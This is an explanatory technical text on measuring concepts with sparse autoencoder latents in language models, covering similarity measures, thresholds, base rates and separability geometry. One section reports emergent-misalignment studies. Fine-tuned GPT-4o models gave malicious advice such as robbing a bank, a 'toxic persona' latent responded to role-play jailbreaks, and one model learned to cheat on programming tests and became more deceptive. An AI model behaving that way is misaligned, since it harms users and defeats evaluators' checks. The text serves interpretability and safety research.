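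A feature direction depends on the SAE's layer, width, sparsity and seed. Another SAE may divide the concept differently, so one SAE is not enough evidence to speak of "the" direction of a concept. Failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another seed might produce one. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that studies making claims about individual latents check whether those latents recur.

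Linear probes and differences of means depend on the labelled examples rather than on an SAE's seed and width. It is more careful to specify both the latent and what it is being compared with. For the letter "S", the general latent in the Gemma Scope SAE has a cosine of about 0.6 with Chanin and colleagues' probe, so other directions may represent the letter as well or better.

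## Measuring alignment with a feature direction and distance from a concept

Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they need to measure how strongly an activation vector expresses that concept. The common measures can rank the same vectors in different orders, mainly because they treat vector length differently and measure from different starting points.

### The measures and how they differ

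Let x be an activation vector, and let w and b be a latent's encoder direction and bias. For simplicity, suppose the SAE's offset b_dec is zero, so centring leaves x unchanged.

The *projection* of x onto w is w · x/‖w‖, which is how far x extends in that direction. Dividing the projection by the length of x gives the cosine. Dividing the pre-activation, w · x + b, by ‖w‖ gives the *signed distance* of x from the latent's hyperplane, where the pre-activation is zero. The Euclidean distance ‖x − μ‖ uses labelled examples instead of a latent, where μ is the average activation vector over the examples that contain the concept.

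The table compares the measures for w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and ReLU, with μ = (3, 3).

| Measure | Question | (3, 4) | (10, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | How far does the vector extend in the direction? | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Cosine | How closely does it point in the direction, whatever its length? | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Pre-activation | What is the latent's score before the sparsity rule? | 4 | 5 | 0 |
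| Latent value | How much of the feature direction does the SAE put in the reconstruction? | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Signed distance to the hyperplane | How far is the vector from where the score is zero? | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance to the class average | How close is the vector to the average example? | 1 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The vector (10, 0) is less aligned with the encoder direction than (3, 4), but it gets a higher pre-activation because it is twice as long. The vector (0.6, 0.8) is perfectly aligned, but it is so short that it only just reaches the hyperplane, and the latent does not activate. It is still closer to the class average than (10, 0), which has the highest latent value.

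The signed distance equals the pre-activation here only because w has length 1. Doubling w and b would double every pre-activation without moving the hyperplane, so raw pre-activations from two latents are not directly comparable. Latent values are easier to compare when every feature direction has length 1, because each value is then the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Using any of these numbers to decide whether a concept is present also requires a threshold.

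Some researchers project activation vectors onto the feature direction instead of using the latent's value. The two can differ a good deal. If e is the reconstruction error, then

dᵢ · (x − b_dec) = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) + dᵢ · e

where the sum runs over all the other latents j. Suppose a latent for sarcasm is silent but one for satire has a value of 10, and their feature directions have a cosine of 0.5. The projection onto the sarcasm direction is then 5, if nothing else contributes. This is misleading for someone who wants to separate sarcasm from satire, but it may help if the SAE has split sarcasm among several latents.

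Distance to a single class average works poorly in a space with many dimensions. Suppose that each of 4,096 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the concept shifts the vector by 3 in some direction. Vectors with the concept are about 64 from their own average, and vectors without it are about 64.07 from that average. Within each group the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so distance barely separates the groups. But their average projections onto the concept's direction differ by three standard deviations.

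Using the distances to both averages solves this problem. If μ₁ is the average with the concept and μ₀ the average without it,

‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀) · x + constant

Subtracting the squared distances from x to the two means cancels the ‖x‖² terms, and with them most of the unrelated variation. The result depends on x only through its dot product with the difference of means, so comparing the two distances amounts to projecting x onto that direction. Straight-line distance is also flawed when a concept forms a curve, because it cuts across the curve instead of following it.

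### Should length count?

Whether a measure should depend on a vector's length depends partly on how the model uses length. In most modern language models, each attention and MLP block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A block therefore receives the same input for the residual vectors x and 2x.

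The length of x still has some effect, because each block adds its update to the original stream rather than to the normalised copy. An update of length 1 at right angles to x turns x by 5.7° if x has length 10, but by only 2.9° if x has length 20.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, measured this effect in Qwen3-8B by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, depending on the layer. When they instead multiplied lengths by factors from 0.5 to 5 and replaced directions with random ones, the ratio was only 2.2 at layer 9 and 11.6 at layer 27. The swaps probably gave higher ratios because two random tokens often have vectors of similar length. Direction mattered more in both tests, especially in late layers, where few blocks remain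 for length to influence.

An SAE's encoder usually reads the residual stream before this normalisation, so it gives longer vectors larger dot products. Naihin and Stambler replace the usual pre-activation with

sᵢ(x) = e^β ‖x_c‖^a cos(x_c, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

Here x_c is the centred activation vector, β sets the overall scale, and a determines how much the vector's length affects the score. With a = 1, the score is the usual dot product of x_c with a unit-length encoder direction, up to a constant factor. With a = 0, the score depends only on the cosine between them. The SAE learns a during training, either as one value for all latents or as a separate value for each.

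In the worked example, ignoring the scale and bias, (3, 4) scores 5 and (10, 0) scores 6 when a = 1. When a = 0.26, they score 1.52 and 1.09, so the better-aligned vector, (3, 4), now ranks first.

The encoder must account for each vector's length, because the decoder has to rebuild the vector at full length. In a short early run with a plain cosine score, the SAE explained less than 1% of the variance and 97% of its latents died.

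For the main comparison, Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. BatchTopK kept an average of 80 latents active per token, and the SAEs differed only in how they scored latents. Naihin and Stambler then tested single latents on eight labelled datasets from SAEBench, which cover properties such as the language of a text, the occupation of a person in a biography and the sentiment of a product review. They picked the latent that best predicted each label and trained a probe on that latent alone.

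| | Dot product | Cosine, one shared a | Cosine, one a per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Average accuracy with one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Accuracy on sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Learned a | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

These figures are averages over three seeds, except the sentiment results, which come from a single seed. No latent learned an *a* above 0.5. In the single-seed results, the version with one *a* per latent improved most at identifying languages, from 0.644 to 0.992 accuracy, and programming languages, from 0.515 to 0.813. It barely improved on product categories.

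The dot product beat this version only on the sentiment dataset, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that vector length carries information about sentiment. The version with a shared *a* relies more on length and did slightly better than the dot product, which fits their suggestion. But the results come from one seed, so the differences may also be due to chance.

Naihin and Stambler conclude that the ordinary SAE wastes most of its dictionary on latents that detect the length of the activation vector. It had 55,789 latents with no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of those latents' activations were on the longest quarter of vectors. They estimate that about 87% of the gain in accuracy comes from latents the ordinary SAE never learned.

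Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that estimate. When they switched a trained SAE to the other score without retraining, accuracy with single latents depended on the new score rather than the one used in training. This suggests that the ordinary dictionary already contains many of the useful directions. Anyone with an ordinary SAE could therefore detect concepts with cosines and keep the original scores for reconstruction.

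The ordinary SAE may also have been an unusually weak baseline. On the longest quarter of vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Errors that large should push the variance explained far below zero, unless a few extremely long vectors account for most of the total variance. The Qwen team left extremely long vectors out of training, which might provide some of the same benefit as cosine scoring.

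The benefit also varies between models. It was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation. Naihin and Stambler could not make a fair comparison for JumpReLU. Cosine scoring also did not make latents easier to describe. An automated test judged about 20% of them interpretable with either score.

### Centring and unequal spread

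The cosine between two vectors depends on the choice of origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average activation vector is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The first cosine mostly reflects a component that all the model's activation vectors share. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that shifting every activation vector by the same amount changes ordinary cosines but not cosines between centred vectors. When comparing an activation vector with an encoder direction, it makes sense to centre the vector using the SAE's own offset. A difference of means needs no centring, because any shared offset cancels in the subtraction.

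Even after centring, entries that vary much more than others can dominate the cosine. Suppose two centred vectors are (50, 1) and (60, −1), and the entries have standard deviations of 50 and 1. The cosine is 0.999, even though the second entries differ by two standard deviations and the first by only 0.2. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1.2, −1), with a cosine of 0.09.

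Unequal variance across directions also makes high cosines more likely by chance. Suppose that half the variance of the centred activation vectors is spread evenly over ten of 4,096 directions, and the other half evenly over the rest. The cosine between two unrelated activation vectors then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, ten times the figure for random directions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, compared with about 13 for random directions.

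In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that feature directions also vary much more along some axes than others, especially in middle layers. They also found that latents active in the same 256-token stretches of text, for example those for mathematics and code, tend to have similar feature directions. Two latents that stand for different concepts can therefore have a fairly high cosine because they are active in the same kinds of document. To judge whether a cosine is high, researchers should compare it with cosines between other latents in the same SAE rather than with the value for random directions.

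A property unrelated to the concept can also distort a comparison. Li and colleagues looked for cases in Gemma 2 2B where the difference between the vectors for Austria and Vienna points in the same direction as the difference between those for Switzerland and Bern. The match was poor at first, partly because the direction with the most variance in an early layer mainly represented word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The differences matched much better after they applied linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that separate labelled groups well relative to the variation within each group. Some of the improvement was inevitable, since the method selects directions in which the groups are compact, but the example still shows how an irrelevant property can hide a relation.

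### The causal inner product

Dividing entries by their standard deviations changes which vectors count as long and which count as orthogonal. The model's predictions do not determine whether this is the right thing to do. At its last step, a language model gives each possible next token y a score, λ · γ(y), where λ is a vector for the context and γ(y) is a vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to transform both vectors without affecting the predictions. For any invertible matrix A and any vector γ₀, replace

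γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀), and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

The score becomes λ · γ(y) − λ · γ₀. Since the second term is the same for every token, it cancels when the model converts scores to probabilities.

For example, let γ₀ be zero and let A double the first entry of each token vector. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but A turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. A context vector of (4, 2) becomes (2, 2). Its scores for the two tokens are 6 and 2 before and after the change, so nobody could tell from the predictions whether the token vectors are orthogonal.

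Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing an inner product based on what the directions mean. Their *causal inner product* replaces the ordinary dot product u · v with (Au) · (Av). The matrix A should make two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to. In practice, they choose A so that the model's token vectors vary equally in every direction (*whitening*). With this inner product, they can use pairs of words that differ in one concept to construct both a probe and a steering vector for that concept. They tested the approach on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

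It is less clear that the orthogonality they found supports this choice of inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. In Yao and colleagues' explanation of the objection, directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can itself make them so. A convincing test would need to show that related concepts stay closer together than unrelated ones. The ordinary dot product is no better justified, though.

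### Comparing two directions

The choice of inner product matters most when researchers compare directions from different methods. A difference of means is a change in the activation vector, while a probe's weights are used to compute a score from that vector. Yao and colleagues show that the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every activation vector x becomes Ax, a difference of means v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep the same scores.

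This explains the earlier example, where the second entry was noisy and the cosine between the difference of means, (1, 1), and the probe's direction, about (1, 0.01), was only 0.71. If we divide the second entry of every activation vector by 10, both entries become equally noisy and the difference of means becomes (1, 0.1). The probe's second weight must be 10 times larger to compensate, so its direction also becomes (1, 0.1), and the cosine is 1. The low cosine came from the units of the second entry, not from a difference in the concept the two methods found.

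Yao and colleagues classify common measures by which changes of coordinates leave them the same. A probe's scores and an SAE's pre-activations stay the same under any invertible linear change if their weights change to match. Cosines between directions stay the same under rotations and uniform scaling but can change under uneven stretching. Distances and steering strengths change even under uniform scaling. Saying that two directions have a cosine of 0.7 therefore requires more assumptions about the space than saying that a probe can detect a concept.

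One reply is that a trained model has only one set of coordinates, so its cosines are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers need to check whether the cosines are stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. It also matters where in the model the cosines are measured. Inside an attention block, the model compares *queries* with *keys*, two kinds of vector computed from the residual stream. A suitable change to the weights can stretch the queries and compress the keys without affecting the output, which makes cosines among keys arbitrary. That change doesn't alter the residual stream, so this objection doesn't apply to cosines measured there.

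### From tokens to whole texts

Researchers can reduce a latent's values on a text to one number by taking the maximum or the average, but the two can rank texts in opposite orders. Suppose a latent has a value of 8 on one token of a 100-token text and zero on the rest, and a value of 0.5 on every token of another 100-token text. The first text has the higher maximum (8 compared with 0.5), and the second has the higher average (0.5 compared with 0.08). The maximum is better for finding a brief mention of a concept, and the average is better for a quality that runs through the whole text, such as a sarcastic tone.

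Text length affects a latent's maximum and average activation differently. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a 100-token text has about a 10% chance of containing an error and a 2,000-token text about 86%. Maximums from long and short texts are therefore hard to compare. Averages avoid this problem, but a single relevant sentence affects the average less as the text gets longer.

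Averaging across tokens before applying a measure can give a different result from averaging afterward. The order does not affect projections or pre-activations, because both are linear up to a constant, but it does affect latent values. For example, if two tokens have pre-activations of 4 and −6, ReLU gives values of 4 and 0, which average 2. Averaging the activation vectors first gives a pre-activation of −1, so the latent value is 0. When vectors are averaged first, one extremely long vector, such as that of the first token, can also determine the direction of the result.

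### Measuring how a whole model changes

The same measures can show how training changes a model. Researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after training, average a latent's values over all the tokens in each case, and subtract one average from the other. OpenAI used this method to study *emergent misalignment*, where "alignment" means that an AI system acts in accordance with human aims, rather than that a vector has a high cosine with a direction.

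Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of these models included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

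To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI researchers trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any training as a chatbot. Sixty-four latents were active on each token. They then calculated how much each latent's average value rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.

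To find out which of these 1,000 latents affected behaviour, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They retested the 40 that caused the most misalignment, each at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This narrowed the set to ten latents. Subtracting these latents' feature directions, instead of adding them, could also make the misaligned models behave better.

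The most effective was latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, particularly those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues scored each prompt by the latent's highest value on it. The AUC for distinguishing these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts was 0.96, meaning that a random jailbreak of this kind scored higher than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. The AUC for distinguishing them from other kinds of jailbreak was 0.93.

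The researchers used averages to compare models, and the increase in latent 10 separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result was partly circular, because they had ranked the latents by their increase in nine of the same models. A second ranking, based on the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts, is more reassuring because it placed latent 10 58th out of 2.1 million and three latents related to sarcasm in the top 100. An investigator who did not know which questions would reveal the problem might still have found these latents by reading their descriptions.

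The latent's average value sometimes rose before the model's answers became misaligned. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, it rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

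However, some models fine-tuned on human-written answers became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers with little increase in latent 10, so a low value did not prove good behaviour. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. No single latent matched the full pattern of bad behaviour in any misaligned model. Steering with latent 10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors. The feature directions of the ten latents were more similar to each other than those of random latents but clearly distinct, so measuring movement along only one of them misses part of the change.

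Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and a language model could easily recognise it in the answers. The fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still worked for the fine-tuned ones. Longer training might change the model's representations so much that that SAE's latents no longer describe them well.

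A later study suggests that the result extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents for safety and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with single latents made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text associated with these latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

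## From a direction to a decision boundary

The measures described so far rank activation vectors, but someone who wants to flag sarcastic texts needs a yes-or-no answer. This requires a decision boundary, the hyperplane w · x = t, where the direction w sets its orientation and the threshold t sets its position. With the earlier w = (0.6, 0.8), both (3, 4) and (3, 1) are classified as having the concept if the threshold is 2, but only (3, 4) is if the threshold is 4.

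Each latent in an SAE has a threshold that separates the vectors on which it is active from those on which it is inactive. Training sets this threshold for reconstruction and sparsity, without using labels or accounting for the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a concept is present at strength a along a feature direction of length 1, nothing else is active, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Activating the concept's latent removes a squared error of a² but adds λ, so it lowers the loss only if a is greater than √λ. The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 0.25 and 1 when λ = 1. Two SAEs trained with these values could therefore have identical feature directions, but on a text that expresses the concept at strength 0.7, the latent would be active only in the first.

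Anyone with labelled examples can choose a different threshold for the same direction. Using the latent's value, they can only set a threshold stricter than the SAE's, because the value is zero for every vector that falls short of the SAE's threshold. Using the pre-activation, they can set a stricter or looser threshold.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

The right threshold depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of texts that contain the concept. A detector might catch 90% of the texts that contain a concept and raise a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one text in 1,000 contains the concept, then in a million texts the detector catches 900 of the 1,000 positives and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% while the detector still caught 90% of the positives.

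A detector's *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of positive texts it catches. On a test set where half the texts contain the concept, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Researchers often build balanced test sets, so a high precision in a paper may be a poor guide to how a detector would perform on ordinary text.

The AUC does not reveal the problem either, because it measures how often a positive example scores higher than a negative one, which does not depend on how rare positives are. Suppose a latent's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for texts without the concept and on 3 for texts with it. Its AUC is 0.98. The table shows what happens at three thresholds when one text in 1,000 contains the concept.

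| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 3.8 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, gives the fewest mistakes when the classes are equally common. When only one text in 1,000 is positive, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is 1.5 + ln(999)/3 = 3.8, where ln(999) is the logarithm of the odds against the concept and 3 is the gap between the averages. But it misses four positive texts out of five. Someone searching for rare but dangerous behaviour might prefer a threshold of 2.5 and check ten alarms to find each real case.

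### The direction that detects a concept

Choosing the threshold well doesn't help much if the direction is poorly suited to detecting the concept. The difference of means is often not the best direction for this, as the comparison with linear probes showed.

Neuroscientists faced this problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a signal's *pattern*, which is how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, from a *filter*, which is the set of weights that extracts the signal. In one of the paper's examples, the first channel records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1), although the pattern is (1, 0).

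The filter is the right choice for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, but a surgeon who read it as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal also comes from the second location. Haufe and colleagues warn that researchers often interpret a classifier's weights as if they were a pattern.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for two equally common classes. Suppose the averages with and without the concept are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Within each class, both entries follow bell curves with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second entry has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it contains no information about the concept.

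Classifying along the difference of means uses only the first entry. The class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the threshold halfway between them is one standard deviation from each, which gives an accuracy of 84%.

The second entry helps because it reveals some of the noise in the first. When the second entry is high, the first is probably high too, whether or not the concept is present. The best linear direction subtracts the predictable part of this noise. In general, it is

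w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, the table of variances and covariances within each class. Here the formula gives (1, −0.8). The averages are still 2 apart along this direction, but the variance of the score falls to

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The standard deviation is then 0.6, and each average is 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold. Accuracy rises from 84% to 95%. The angle between the two directions is about 39° (cosine 0.78).

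Haufe and colleagues show how to turn a linear filter back into a pattern. For a single filter, this amounts to multiplying it by the covariance matrix. In this example, the first entry becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the second becomes 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the result points along (1, 0), as it should.

### Encoder directions as filters

An SAE has both kinds of direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of vision networks, matches an SAE's encoder with filters and its decoder with patterns. The terms are confusing because neuroscientists say a pattern describes how the brain *encodes* a signal, but an SAE's patterns are in its *decoder*.

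Much of the noise that an SAE's encoder has to remove comes from other concepts. In the two-class example, most of the variation within each class lies along (1, 1), as it would if another concept had that direction. The filter (1, −0.8) is at 84° to (1, 1), so it responds only weakly to the other concept. The study of vision networks also tests filters that are exactly perpendicular to the patterns of all the other concepts, which completely removes interference from those concepts. An SAE with 65,000 feature directions in 4,096 dimensions cannot do this for every latent.

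*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies SAEs to vectors that represent whole texts. The average cosine between a latent's encoder direction and its feature direction was 0.57, an angle of about 55°. The two directions were closer for latents whose feature directions overlapped little with any others. This fits the explanation that encoder directions differ from feature directions because this reduces interference.

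An encoder direction is therefore a better starting point for detection than the matching feature direction. It is still not the best filter for a human-labelled concept, because training adjusts the encoder to make the latent's value useful for reconstruction, and the latent may cover only part of the concept.

For steering, however, the difference of means is preferable to the filter. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the average vector without the concept, (−1, 0), gives the average vector with it, (1, 0). Adding (2, −1.6), which points along the filter, gives (1, −1.6). This vector would be rare in either class, because the two entries normally rise and fall together. A classifier would detect the concept, but the language model's remaining computation would start from a vector unlike those it usually produces.

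### Half-spaces and competition

A latent's *activation region* is the set of activation vectors on which it is active. With ReLU, this region is a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. JumpReLU also gives a half-space, with the hyperplane moved to the latent's learned threshold.

Two properties of half-spaces limit what a ReLU latent can detect. Half-spaces extend without end, so they include vectors far from any the language model has produced. They are also *convex*, meaning that a half-space containing two points contains the line segment between them. If sentiment varied along a single line from hostile to enthusiastic, no ReLU latent could be active on all neutral reviews without also being active on the hostile or the enthusiastic ones. For a latent to detect only neutral reviews, those reviews would also have to differ from both in some other direction.

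TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so the region where one latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a one-dimensional input x, three latents and k = 2. The scores are 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. At x = 0 they are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is not selected. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so it is selected at both points. Its region has two separate parts, x < −1 and x > 1, even though its own score is constant.

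Competition between latents can help or harm detection. Suppose a latent has a positive score on 100 texts with a concept and 60 without it. If stronger latents displace it on 10 of the texts with the concept and 50 of those without, its precision rises from 63% to 90%, but it misses a tenth of the texts with the concept. Zhang and colleagues found a harmful case in a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where absorption left a latent for words starting with "s" inactive on 682 such tokens. On most of these tokens, the latent's score was positive but too low to be among the top k. A detector that used the pre-activation could therefore recover many of them, but it would also raise more false alarms.

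Without encoder biases, stretching a centred activation vector multiplies every score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK selects the same latents. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the regions where each latent is active as unions of pyramids that start at the SAE's offset and widen without end. Such a latent can distinguish concepts that lie at different angles, but not two that differ only in strength. Cosine scoring similarly removes the effect of length.

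### When a boundary exists

Whether one latent can pick out a concept depends on where the concept's examples lie relative to all other examples. To analyze this, Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. The set of inputs that activate a latent is therefore also a concept, even if no word describes it. By this definition, a neuron that responds to cats and cars is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for.

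They also consider groups of latents that must all be active together. Such a group can match a concept in three increasingly demanding ways:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | All the latents in the group are active on every example of the concept |
| Separation | Detection, and at least one latent in the group is silent on every other example in the data |
| Approximation | The group's shared region matches the concept across the whole space, including parts with no data, with an error of at most ε |

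"Detection" is weaker here than in ordinary use because it allows false alarms, which only separation excludes. A latent that is active on every input therefore detects every concept.

The condition for separation uses the *convex hull* of a set of points, which consists of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of its examples does not meet the convex hull of all the other examples. (With infinitely many examples, the second hull must include its edge.)

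The proof uses the fact that the score of a weighted average of points is the weighted average of their scores. If a latent's score is positive on every example of the concept, it is also positive everywhere in their convex hull. If its score is zero or negative on all the other examples, the same is true throughout their hull. A point in both hulls would need a score that is both positive and not positive, so the hulls cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, we can find a closest pair of points, one in each hull. The hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between these points separates the two sets.

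Several latents together can separate some concepts that a single latent cannot. Zhang and colleagues prove that some finite group of latents can separate a concept if and only if no other example lies in, or arbitrarily close to, the convex hull of the concept's own examples. The other examples can surround this hull, because each latent in the group only has to exclude some of them.

For example, neutral, plain prose might form a small disc around (0, 0) on a plane, with enthusiastic texts around (2, 0), hostile ones around (−2, 0), very formal ones around (0, 2) and slang around (0, −2), all in discs of radius 0.5. The neutral texts lie inside the convex hull of the other four groups, so no single latent can separate them from those groups.

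Two latents are enough to detect neutral prose. Let A be active where x₁ + x₂ < 1, which excludes the enthusiastic and formal texts. Let B be active where x₁ + x₂ > −1, which excludes the hostile and slangy texts. Only neutral prose activates both. Someone who looked at A alone would find a mixture of hostile, slangy and neutral texts and might discard it as polysemantic, even though it is half of an accurate detector.

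Now suppose the concept is "any marked style", which covers all four outer groups. Its convex hull contains the neutral texts, so no group of latents that must all be active can separate it from them. But a rule that requires only one of several latents to be active would work, since one latent could be active where x₁ + x₂ > 1 and another where x₁ + x₂ < −1. The theorem does not cover such rules, which are also the natural choice when an SAE has split a concept into several latents.

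The convex hull conditions are also easy to satisfy by chance when there are few examples. Unless the points lie in some special arrangement, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate up to 4,097 examples into any two groups, even groups assigned at random. Separating a few thousand labelled examples therefore doesn't show that a boundary exists for the concept in general.

Approximation is harder than separation because it also depends on the parts of the space that contain no texts. Latents A and B are both active at (50, −50), which is far from all the texts. The group needs more latents to exclude such points. Zhang and colleagues show that a group can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept is convex, apart from differences that have zero probability.

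The number of latents needed to approximate a region can be very large. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, one bound on the error from using m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, but about 1,000 times as many in 21 dimensions.

### Boundaries that trained SAEs learn

The theorems establish which boundaries are possible if we can choose the encoder's weights freely and add as many latents as we need. Zhang and colleagues stress that they do not establish whether training finds those boundaries. A boundary that separates a concept perfectly may not improve reconstruction or sparsity.

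Both groups of researchers tested trained SAEs on artificial concepts in two dimensions. They scored latents with *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It equals 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either P or R is low. The detector with 8% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.15.

Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters at equal angles around a centre, alternately 1 and 3 units away. A half-plane can separate each outer cluster from the rest, and ReLU and JumpReLU latents did so with an F1 of 1. Each inner cluster lies inside the convex hull of the others, so no half-plane can isolate it. For one inner cluster, F1 never exceeded 0.5 with either type of latent. Geometry explains only part of this shortfall, because a half-plane could contain an inner cluster and only one outer cluster, giving an F1 of about 0.67, but training did not find it.

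TopK also performed worse than its geometry allows. The clusters are 60° apart and narrow enough to separate almost perfectly by angle alone, but TopK's F1 scores for the inner and outer clusters were similar and fairly low. One possible reason is that the SAE had 128 latents for a two-dimensional space. If the latents were spread evenly around a circle and k were 4, each would cover only about 11°, which is narrower than an inner cluster.

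Zhang and colleagues used eight clusters and combined latents chosen by their individual F1 scores. For a surrounded cluster, one ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and seven together reached 0.89. With TopK, F1 rose from 0.44 for one latent to 0.96 for three. This shows that several latents in a trained SAE can together form a boundary that no single latent provides. But these are the best results from ten training runs, and about half of the 16 latents were active on an average input, a much larger fraction than in SAEs for language models.

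A concept can also need several latents when one would be enough in principle. A single half-plane can separate a cluster on the edge, but in one ReLU SAE the best latent for such a cluster had an F1 of only 0.48, while three latents together reached almost 1. A concept that needs several latents therefore doesn't necessarily have complicated geometry.

The pattern was similar with real data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors for photographs from ten classes, and for sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. Combining five ReLU latents raised F1 for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. For one-star sentences, combining three latents raised F1 only from 0.54 to 0.59. For 13 of the 15 classes, the best ReLU score came from combining more than one latent.

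Yet for 12 of the 15 classes, the best score with either rule came from a single TopK latent. Because TopK latents compete to be active, the region where one is active can have many sides, each set by another latent, so a single latent can take the place of several half-spaces. In that case, the good score depends on the whole dictionary, and applying a threshold to that latent's encoder direction would not reproduce it.

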